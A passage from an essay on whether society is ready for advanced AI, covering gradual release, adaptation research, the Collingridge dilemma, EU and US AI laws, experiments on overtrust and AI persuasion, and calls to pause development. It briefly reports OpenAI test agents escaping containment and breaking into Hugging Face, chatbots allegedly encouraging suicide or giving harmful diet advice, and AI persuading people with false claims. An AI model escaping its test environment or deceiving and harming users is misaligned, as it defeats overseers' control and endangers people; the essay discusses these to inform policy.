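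The break-ins fit poorly with the argument for gradual release. OpenAI did learn from them, since it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. But California's attorney general has sued the company for failing to contain *experimental* systems, an allegation it disputes, and Hugging Face was not a customer trying out a new product. Gradual release assumes that the developer decides when outsiders encounter a system, but an agent that escapes from a test reaches them before anyone has decided to release it.

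The people harmed while society learns may also not be the ones who benefit from the lessons. Altman expects people to do far more good than bad with AI, and he may be right, but that would not help a pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam while society is still learning to recognise one. Advocates of gradual release need to explain how they would compensate her, as well as how other pensioners will avoid similar scams.

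The public also does not automatically learn what a developer learns. OpenAI can see how people use its systems, but outsiders see only what it chooses to share. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a new model. Without such a board, independent testers may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results.

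### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes more precisely what society would have to do. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, given which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. For climate change, the equivalent is building flood defences rather than cutting emissions.

They think society will need such defences because controls on AI systems weaken over time. Training the language model GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, governments would have to watch smaller and smaller developers. Users can also strip the safeguards from many models cheaply, and thieves can steal models.

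Bernardi and colleagues classify adaptation by when it interrupts the harm. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write e-mails that trick a weapons company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt, for example by hiding its employees' contact details (*avoidance*). It can train staff to spot such e-mails and give very few employees access to sensitive files (*defence*). It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign state that buys the stolen files cannot rely on them (*remedy*).

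To find such measures, society has to assess the risks, choose responses, carry them out, check whether they work, and repeat this as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues call a society that can do this well *resilient*. This is one of the more usable definitions of readiness because an outsider can check each stage, for instance by asking whether a country's hospitals have rehearsed working without computers.

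Adapting to AI can include restraining it. Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in certain high-stakes decisions until the systems prove trustworthy, to keep people from gradually handing over control to machines. Weizenbaum would have wanted some of those limits to be permanent, but until the systems prove trustworthy, the two policies would be the same in practice. The paper also recommends that companies release their most advanced systems in stages, to give society more time.

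Its examples are less encouraging about how fast societies learn. Pedestrian deaths on British roads fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not just because people became more careful. Smoking is a harder case for the view that use brings understanding, because millions of people smoked every day for decades without discovering that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Researchers established the link around 1950 by comparing the habits of patients with and without the disease, and governments then took decades more to act. Bernardi and colleagues expect AI's harms to be more indirect and harder to trace than those of smoking. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than society can solve them, and that some of the damage may be irreversible.

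### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have more time than that. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. A new capability in a laboratory changes little until companies build products around it, workers change how they do their jobs, and regulators approve. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, for example, gained little until they redesigned the whole factory, which took decades. In a set of slides on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" as well.

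If Kapoor and Narayanan are right, institutions can learn from AI as it spreads. They recommend promoting its use and strengthening resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In a September 2025 guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that policymakers will have to react nimbly because nobody can foresee AI's effects.

The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with those who call AI a normal technology about jobs, but not about danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) concluded that AI is not normal, partly because it develops abilities that even its developers did not expect. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, also grants that the labour market may still be recognisable in 2035, but argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology.

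In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply to Thompson and concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can download a new system the same day, while a hospital may need two years to buy and install one. Slow adoption protects jobs much better than it protects hospitals, and it may increase the harm if defenders adopt AI more slowly than attackers do.

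Supporters of this reply have to base their case against restraint on AI's usefulness for defence. They point out that security researchers have long had automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person can. These tools were free to everyone, and they helped defenders more than attackers. They also note that the American government tried in the 1990s to restrict encryption, the technology that later made online banking possible. Finally, they argue that keeping AI from people who would misuse it would delay them by only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

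A few months can help a great deal if defenders use them to repair systems they already know are vulnerable. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and think testing models before release could help if it gives defenders time. They object to larger powers, such as licences for every release, which they expect governments to keep extending. Their comparison with nuclear weapons is less convincing. They write that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. This overlooks the data centres that training requires, though controlling those would do little about capabilities that have already spread.

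Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislators, agencies, hospitals and power companies to work together, and they do not think the American government is good at this. They admit that restricting a few companies is easier. Their explanation is close to the premise of the readiness argument, that institutions are not up to the task. They conclude that people should repair the institutions. An advocate of restraint can agree but ask what should happen to AI until the institutions are repaired.

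A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that the argument for waiting and adapting does not count against laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes the "normal technology" view, on which society has a chance to adapt with ordinary policies, as only one of two schools of thought. The other expects superintelligence to develop and spread faster than anything before it, so people who hold that view cannot count on society having decades to learn by using AI.

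### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge explained why societies often regulate technology badly. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars raised from unpaved roads. Nobody could then have justified strict controls by predicting traffic jams and suburbs, and once people had built their towns around the car, controls were very hard to impose.

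The *Collingridge dilemma* is a problem for advocates of restraint because they have to decide early. OpenAI's 2019 announcement shows how easily a careful forecast can be wrong. It listed fake news and spam among the dangers of language models, and "more capable dialogue agents" among the benefits. By 2025, some of the most painful complaints about AI came from parents who said that chatbots had encouraged their children to kill themselves.

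One problem with learning by using AI is that people will learn late. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that organisations come to depend on programs they can no longer correct. A company that replaces its junior staff with AI may discover after five years that the system makes serious mistakes, and by then it will have no experienced people to take over. Gradual release gives people earlier warning, but it also gives them more time to build their habits and businesses around the product.

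Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to look actively for signs that they were wrong. This advice favours running a model on the company's own computers, where the company can withdraw it, over publishing it, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing it. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, someone leaked the model after 12 days, which ended the trial period early.

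The same advice favours a pause with a fixed end over a permanent ban, because legislators can let the pause lapse. But even a pause takes time to reverse, because a laboratory that has lost its staff cannot reopen immediately.

### How fast the law has learned

The European Union's AI Act, the first broad law on AI from a major power, is a test of whether institutions learn from exposure to AI. The table gives its main dates.

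| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposed the Act, with no specific duties for general-purpose models |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agreed on a text that included such duties |
| August 2024 | The Act entered into force |
| February 2025 | Its first bans took effect |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models took effect |
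| July 2026 | A new law postponed most duties for high-risk uses |
| August 2026 | Those duties would have begun under the original Act |
| December 2027 | They are now due to begin |

The first part of this history supports the reply. Legislators had started to discuss general-purpose models before ChatGPT, but they wrote most of the rules after millions of people had used it. Europe's 2021 proposal, if passed unchanged, would have barely covered the most important AI products of the next few years.

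The postponement is harder to explain as learning. Using AI can show people what rules they need, but it does not produce the technical standards and enforcement authorities that those rules depend on. The high-risk duties require companies to test, document and allow human oversight of systems used for purposes such as choosing job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Legislators had known about the dangers since 2021, so they did not need more experience to discover them. The Commission proposed the delay largely because the standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the duties.

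A 16-month delay is long by AI's standards. Carlsmith cited an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, it will fall by three-quarters during the delay. The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties start, unless their makers change the design significantly. A later start therefore exempts more systems, and Collingridge thought established systems like these were the hardest to change.

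The same law also responds quickly to a harm that people discovered through use. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that the law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. European lawmakers therefore used one law both to act on what they had learned and to delay other rules. They acted fastest where the harm was obvious and a simple ban was enough.

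California's record is similarly mixed. Its governor vetoed a strict safety bill for advanced AI in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The state then passed a milder law, in force since January 2026, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Another California law that took effect the same day requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The state did learn from people's use of AI, but legislators passed the chatbot law only after children had died and their parents had testified and sued.

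Other states learned from California. New York's RAISE Act also requires safety plans and incident reports from large developers, and it takes effect in January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024, with broad rules against discrimination by automated systems, and in 2025 delayed its start from February to June 2026. It is hard to tell how much of this caution came from experience and how much from lobbying, since companies that dislike a law have good reason to say it needs more thought.

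The incident reports may matter most, because they give officials information that they would otherwise get from newspapers or lawsuits. But the reports don't slow AI down while officials read them. When Europe's institutions were not ready for the high-risk duties, legislators postponed the duties and let companies keep selling the systems. They could instead have kept new high-risk systems off the market until the standards were finished, as regulators do with new medicines until they pass their trials. That would have delayed some useful products, but it would also have given companies a strong reason to help finish the standards. Under the postponement, companies benefit if the standards are late again.

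## What experiments show about people's misjudgement of AI, 2016 to 2026

Advocates of gradual release assume that people who use AI learn what it can and cannot do. Joseph Weizenbaum expected people to keep misjudging it and to make bad decisions as a result. He relied mostly on anecdotes about ELIZA, but psychologists have since tested both views in experiments on thousands of people.

### Crediting programs with feeling

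In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100. About 57% gave it more than 1, compared with 67% in a survey roughly a year earlier. But the median rating was only 6, so most participants seem to have thought ChatGPT was probably not conscious but didn't want to rule it out.

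The Collective Intelligence Project surveyed people from over 70 countries and reports that 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. The figure combines two different experiences, since a program can recognise that a user is sad without being conscious. People may also mean different things by "conscious". According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, the researchers who ran the earlier American survey said that non-experts do not understand consciousness as a neuroscientist would. They also found that frequent users were more likely to think these programs had some consciousness. Using the programs evidently does not remove the belief, though people who already hold it may also use them more.

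The belief that a chatbot is conscious may not be a mistake. According to *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), most experts see little or no evidence that any current chatbot is conscious, but that is a good reason to consider it unlikely, not to be certain it is false. Technical knowledge does not always prevent overconfidence. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient because it could discuss emotions and morality.

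Some people talk as if a program had a mind without believing that it does. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Weizenbaum's secretary, who confided in a program she knew to be a machine, may have been doing much the same.

Such beliefs matter to the readiness argument mainly if they lead to bad decisions. Colombatto and colleagues asked participants to guess which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then offered them advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious were no more willing to follow the advice. Those who credited it with emotions followed the advice slightly less, and those who credited it with intelligence followed the advice considerably more.

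In 1966 Weizenbaum feared that if a program seemed to understand, people would also think its judgement worth trusting. The experiment fits that fear if understanding means intelligence, but not if it means feeling. However, participants had no reason to want sympathy during a quiz about populations. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband might be more impressed by its apparent concern.

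### Following wrong advice

In the 2016 study *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a room. Half of them saw it do this badly. A few minutes later, the researchers set off a fire alarm, released artificial smoke and had the robot point out an escape route. All 26 volunteers followed it, including those who had seen it fail. The sample was small, and the volunteers may have assumed that the experiment would not put them in real danger.

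More recent experiments use language models and much larger samples. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about tiny visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle. Participants could always answer "I don't know". The researchers chose questions that their AI system almost always got wrong, so that following its advice would be a mistake.

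In one of the five experiments, with 812 people, participants without AI answered "I don't know" to 17% of the questions and got 28% right. When they could consult the AI, they answered "I don't know" to only 1% and got 10% right, yet their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76. The effect was similar in a later experiment where the advice appeared unrequested.

Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so guessing made money on average only if the chance of being right was above 50%. Participants with AI were right about 17% of the time, so a guess lost them about 7 cents on average, but they declined to answer only 2% of the questions. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, participants with AI declined to answer 8%, compared with 41% for people without AI.

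These results show that people are bad at noticing when a usually reliable source has reached its limits. They do not show that consulting AI is foolish, because the best models available at the time answered most of the questions correctly, and someone who has found chatbots reliable has good reason to believe the next answer. The stakes were also trivial. A participant could lose 10 cents, and a surgeon might be more careful.

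### When people learn from mistakes

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the claim that people learn by using AI. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For the first four conversations, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue always for the right answer, always for the wrong one, or for each half the time. They then measured how much people trusted it in the fifth.

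When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned whether a chatbot was reliable. They followed it 67% of the time if it had been right before, and 21% of the time if it had been wrong. When they never saw the correct answers, they followed a chatbot 48% of the time if it had always been wrong, and only 38% of the time if it had always been right. The researchers did not regard this difference as meaningful, but people had clearly not noticed which chatbot was reliable.

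The first of the four experiments used 123 students from a single university, and a trial had shown that students did no better than chance on the questions. People might detect bad advice more easily on subjects they know. With that reservation, the result supports gradual release where users soon discover whether the AI was right, as a programmer does when code crashes. But someone who asks a chatbot how to invest a pension may not find out for thirty years, and by then millions of others may have taken the same advice.

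People also trust AI too little. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice three-quarters of the time. Participants rejected its advice in 30.5% of all trials, and in about two-thirds of these cases the advice was correct. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the advice, but they can have been right at most 64% of the time. The same participants also trusted the system too much, accepting about 61% of its wrong advice.

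More detailed advice did not help people tell good advice from bad. When the system gave more detail, people accepted 77% of its correct advice, up from 68%, but rejected only 35% of its wrong advice, down from 44%. The explanations made people more trusting, which helped only because the advice was usually right.

Researchers have long known about this distrust, which they call algorithm aversion. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) notes that some users hesitate to accept predictions that are substantially more accurate than people's own, and that this can do as much harm as trusting too much. For example, a patient with a tumour can be harmed as much by ignoring a correct warning as by believing a false reassurance.

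Warnings seem to correct misjudgement less well than practice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which it did not help to show people the familiar notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. It also cites work on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think for themselves, for example by having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This can reduce their reliance on wrong advice. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, feedback was what helped, so a hospital that tests whether its doctors catch a program's errors should also tell them which ones they missed.

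### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people from an online survey pool in Britain with human or AI partners who tried to persuade them. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person.

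The AI systems moved people's ratings by about 13 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 8.3 for elite debaters. The debaters included four world champions, who had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They did not improve significantly after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

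The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. This suggests that a regulator worried about political chatbots could use an unusually mild form of restraint, limiting how much they write but not how capable the underlying model is.

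It is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing good arguments, but the participants were bad at telling good arguments from invented ones. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones. This evidence supports Weizenbaum more directly than the surveys about consciousness do, although people were apparently no better at detecting false claims from human partners.

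The effect also faded. The researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. By then, the AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI about donating gave 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else, while professional fundraisers raised donations by less than 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

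A campaign could not easily reproduce these results with voters. The participants were paid to read and answer messages for a quarter of an hour, whereas most people would close the chat. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that in politics, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. If many people talk politics with a chatbot every week, the effects might add up, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

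### Heavy use and dependence

Weizenbaum reported that ELIZA's users quickly became deeply involved with it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which OpenAI and MIT studied this kind of involvement. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation.

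People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after researchers adjusted for their initial scores. The voice versions at first seemed better than text on loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users.

This result does not show that heavy use made people lonely. The researchers assigned the chatbot version and the topic at random, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and someone whose friends had moved away that month might well have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group that went without a chatbot. The average participant spent only 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and began with little dependence on it, so the trial provides little evidence about teenagers who spend whole evenings with an artificial companion.

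### From individuals to institutions

The readiness argument is about society as well as individuals, but none of these experiments studied a parliament, an army or a hospital. Institutions can correct their members' mistakes, for instance by asking for a second opinion, but they can also make those mistakes worse if everybody consults the same AI system.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three doctors each misread 10% of scans, their mistakes are independent, and the hospital goes with the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two doctors are wrong, which happens in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of cases. If all three defer to a program that misreads 5% of scans, the hospital will misread 5% too. Deferring to the program makes each doctor more accurate but almost doubles the hospital's error rate.

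Shared mistakes are a reason to worry about a society in which hundreds of millions of people ask the same few AI systems for advice. But they are also easier to correct than the mistakes of individual doctors, because a developer who discovers one can correct it for every user at once. The experiments on individuals make it plausible that institutions will misjudge when to trust AI, but they cannot show how often institutions would catch the errors. Measuring that would require records of real decisions, and companies and governments publish few of them.

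### Machine therapy

Weizenbaum thought machine therapy so wrong that no decent scientist should work on it. In 2025, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, researchers at Dartmouth College, published *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, the first clinical trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI. The trial included 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. About half used the chatbot, Therabot, for four weeks and could keep using it for another four, while the rest waited for access.

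Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, and anxiety symptoms by 31%. These figures compare users' symptoms before and after the trial, so they include people who would have recovered anyway, but users also improved significantly more than people on a waiting list. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

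People on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which may make them feel worse. Part of the difference may therefore come from simply getting attention. A comparison with human therapists would be more informative. The evidence on older therapy chatbots is also modest. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found short-term improvement in depression but mixed results for anxiety.

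Therabot also relied on staff, who had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and correct 13 unsuitable replies. Michael Heinz, who led the study, warned that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

Most people who confide in a chatbot use one that nobody supervises in this way. In *It happened to be the perfect thing* (Siddals, Torous and Coxon, 2024), 19 people who used ordinary chatbots for their mental health described benefits such as better relationships and recovery from loss. But *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes the Dartmouth researchers as saying that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated" for treating clinical-level symptoms.

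In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans and drawn him away from his family. OpenAI denies responsibility. That October the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, which would be more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them were probably in danger before they opened ChatGPT, so the estimate doesn't measure the harm ChatGPT has done, though it does indicate how many vulnerable people bad replies could harm.

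A tested chatbot can become unsafe when someone changes it. An American eating disorders charity withdrew its chatbot Tessa in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight. Researchers had tested a version that could give only prepared answers, but the supplier had since added generative AI.

The Therabot trial is evidence against Weizenbaum's claim that one person can help another with an emotional problem only by sharing the other's experience of it. Therabot seems to have helped patients even though it has never experienced depression. The trial did not test his moral objection that patients would come to see themselves as objects, because the researchers measured symptoms and the patients' bond with the program, not what the patients thought of themselves. The researchers were surprised that people treated Therabot almost like a friend. That may suggest the patients did not feel like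 objects, but Weizenbaum might have found it just as disturbing.

The United States also has too few therapists. Dartmouth reports one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone, and almost three-quarters of Therabot's users were getting no other treatment. Anyone who thinks machine therapy is degrading still has to say what these people should do instead. Weizenbaum would probably have answered that a rich country could train more therapists. That is true, but training them would take years.

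### Speech recognition

Weizenbaum predicted that speech recognition would cost too much for hospitals and that governments would use it to listen to telephone calls. The first prediction eventually proved wrong. Programs that let people dictate continuous speech to a home computer went on sale in 1997 for a few hundred dollars, and in 2022 OpenAI released a capable speech recognition system that anyone could download for free. Doctors now dictate their notes, as supporters of the research had promised, and people talk to ChatGPT for company.

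His second prediction was largely right. In 2015, The Intercept published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency. They describe how the agency turned recorded calls into rough transcripts that analysts could search by keyword. It had done this in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, but it is unclear from the documents how far it did the same with Americans' calls. Some American prisons also use software to transcribe inmates' calls and search them for suspicious words.

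A 1978 US law required a special court's permission for most national security wiretaps inside the country, but it did not stop the agency from transcribing calls abroad.

Joshua Lederberg predicted both large-scale wiretapping and relief for millions of office workers who typed out other people's words. He was right about the wiretapping, and most of the typists' jobs did disappear, but largely because of a different invention, the personal computer, which managers began to use to type for themselves. Even a forecaster who correctly predicts a technology's uses may therefore be wrong about how much good it will do, which makes it harder to decide in advance whether to restrain it.

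It is still hard to say whether Weizenbaum should have persuaded his colleagues to refuse the work. People who cannot use their hands can now write by speaking, and deaf people can read captions of live conversations. But the technology is also used for surveillance, and most of the victims do not know about it.

### Experts misjudge AI too

Experts, on whom society might rely if the public misjudges AI, can misjudge it too. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks a panel of AI scientists, economists and others to predict how the technology will develop. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the institute asked how well the best AI system would do on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey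 closed.

The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A reader commenting below its post gave a reason for caution about this result. The set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had together solved three, though none had solved more than one. But in a September 2025 paper, the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) had underestimated AI on three other tests.

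The public expects even slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

Weizenbaum worried that people would overrate computers, but a person can overrate what today's chatbot understands and underrate what next year's will be able to do. The two mistakes make each other worse, because people give present systems too much responsibility when they trust them too much, and see no hurry to prepare for stronger ones when they expect slow progress.

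Experts have sometimes expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Recent experts may also have judged AI's effects on society better than its scores on programming tests, because companies and governments will not necessarily use AI for everything it can do. But a legislature that relied on the median expert forecast in December 2025 would have thought it had until 2030 to prepare for programming skills that arrived within weeks.

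## Calls to pause or slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

Few of those experiments had taken place when the first large campaign for a pause began with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The open letter was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

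The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the institute's open letter within a week. The count later passed 31,000. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not have affected most AI research or any product already on sale.

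The signers feared loss of control because laboratories were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand or reliably control. They also thought society was unready. They wrote that nobody was planning for advanced AI with the care it required, and that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about it for everyone. They wanted society to have a chance to adapt and "not rush unprepared into a fall".

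The signers wanted the laboratories to use the six-month pause mainly to write shared safety rules, and six months might have been enough for that. But they also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, more public money for safety research, and institutions to deal with economic and political disruption. By comparison, the European Union took more than three years to pass its AI Act. The signers asked for this work to go on alongside the pause but did not make the end of the pause depend on it, so the pause addressed the danger of losing control of AI much better than it addressed society's unreadiness.

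No laboratory announced a pause. In April 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an earlier draft of the letter, not agreeing to its demand.

### Replies in 2023

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist and co-founder of Google Brain, responded to the letter in an online discussion in April. LeCun would accept regulation of products but not of research, because he thought people would learn to make AI safe through research. He believed nobody yet had a design for human-level AI, and asked how engineers could design seat belts for a car that did not exist.

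LeCun's distinction between research and products has become harder to defend. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were part of a test, so a law that covered only products would not have applied to them.

Ng had already objected that only governments could make every laboratory stop, and that governments should not pause technologies they do not understand. He agreed with the signers that officials were unready, but saw this as a reason not to pause. A pause is easier for officials to enforce than most regulation, since they only have to check whether a company is training a system above some limit. Even that would have been hard in 2023, because the signers had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4" and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

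Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticized the letter for different reasons, although it cited a paper of theirs on the dangers of language models. They wrote that the signers were worrying about imaginary digital minds while companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with synthetic text. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results. A six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4 would not have addressed harm from GPT-4 itself.

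Gebru and her colleagues also rejected the idea that society should adapt to whatever a few rich companies choose to build. This is a serious criticism of how people often talk about readiness, because people who treat AI like a natural disaster they must prepare for may forget that companies choose to build it and that society can refuse it. But their approach also depends on capable institutions, since a disclosure law achieves little without officials who can understand what companies disclose.

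### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree "that it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the signers. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later counted more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates.

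One signer stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The ban need not be permanent, though, because the call states the conditions for lifting it.

The signers' condition about science concerns society's readiness as well as loss of control, because it requires scientists to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely, not just that it *could* be. Scientists might know how to build a safe system and still expect a hurried company to cut corners. To agree that it will be done safely, they would have to trust the developers and whoever supervises them.

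The condition about public support tests whether people consent, but people can consent to something they misjudge. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can change people's views in a short conversation, even with false claims. The effect fades within months, but it could last long enough to influence a referendum. A developer that wanted the ban lifted could use its own systems to campaign for its removal.

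The statement sets no threshold for either condition and names no one to decide when they have been met. That is understandable in a statement that had to be acceptable to both Bannon and Hinton, but a law written the same way would leave every dispute to a court or a president. The signers also did not ask for particular laws or regulators, so the public could approve and scientists could agree while no agency had the power to shut down a system that went wrong.

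### Warnings from inside the companies

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei doubted the maturity of humanity's "social, political, and technological systems" (quoted in Quartz) but asked for little restraint. He regarded a substantial slowdown as unrealistic. He hoped to keep advanced chips from autocracies and let democracies use some of the resulting lead to work more carefully. He wrote that governments should intervene "as surgically as possible". The journalist Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found these remedies more worth reading than the warnings.

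By the summer Amodei was more impatient with governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. His complaint was that a wise legislature is no use in an emergency if it finishes deliberating after the emergency is over.

In July, over 1,300 employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", with signatories from every American frontier developer. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. They were worried about what companies call *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

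The employees were asking for the ability to slow AI development, and had not yet asked anyone to use it. They argued that governments were not ready to do this, because even if all of them wanted to slow AI down, none would know how to check that the others had done so. Fist and Khan make a similar case in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, written for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They are unsure how dangerous automated research will be, so they favour preparations that would cost little if the danger proved overblown, a modest demand that is hard to argue with.

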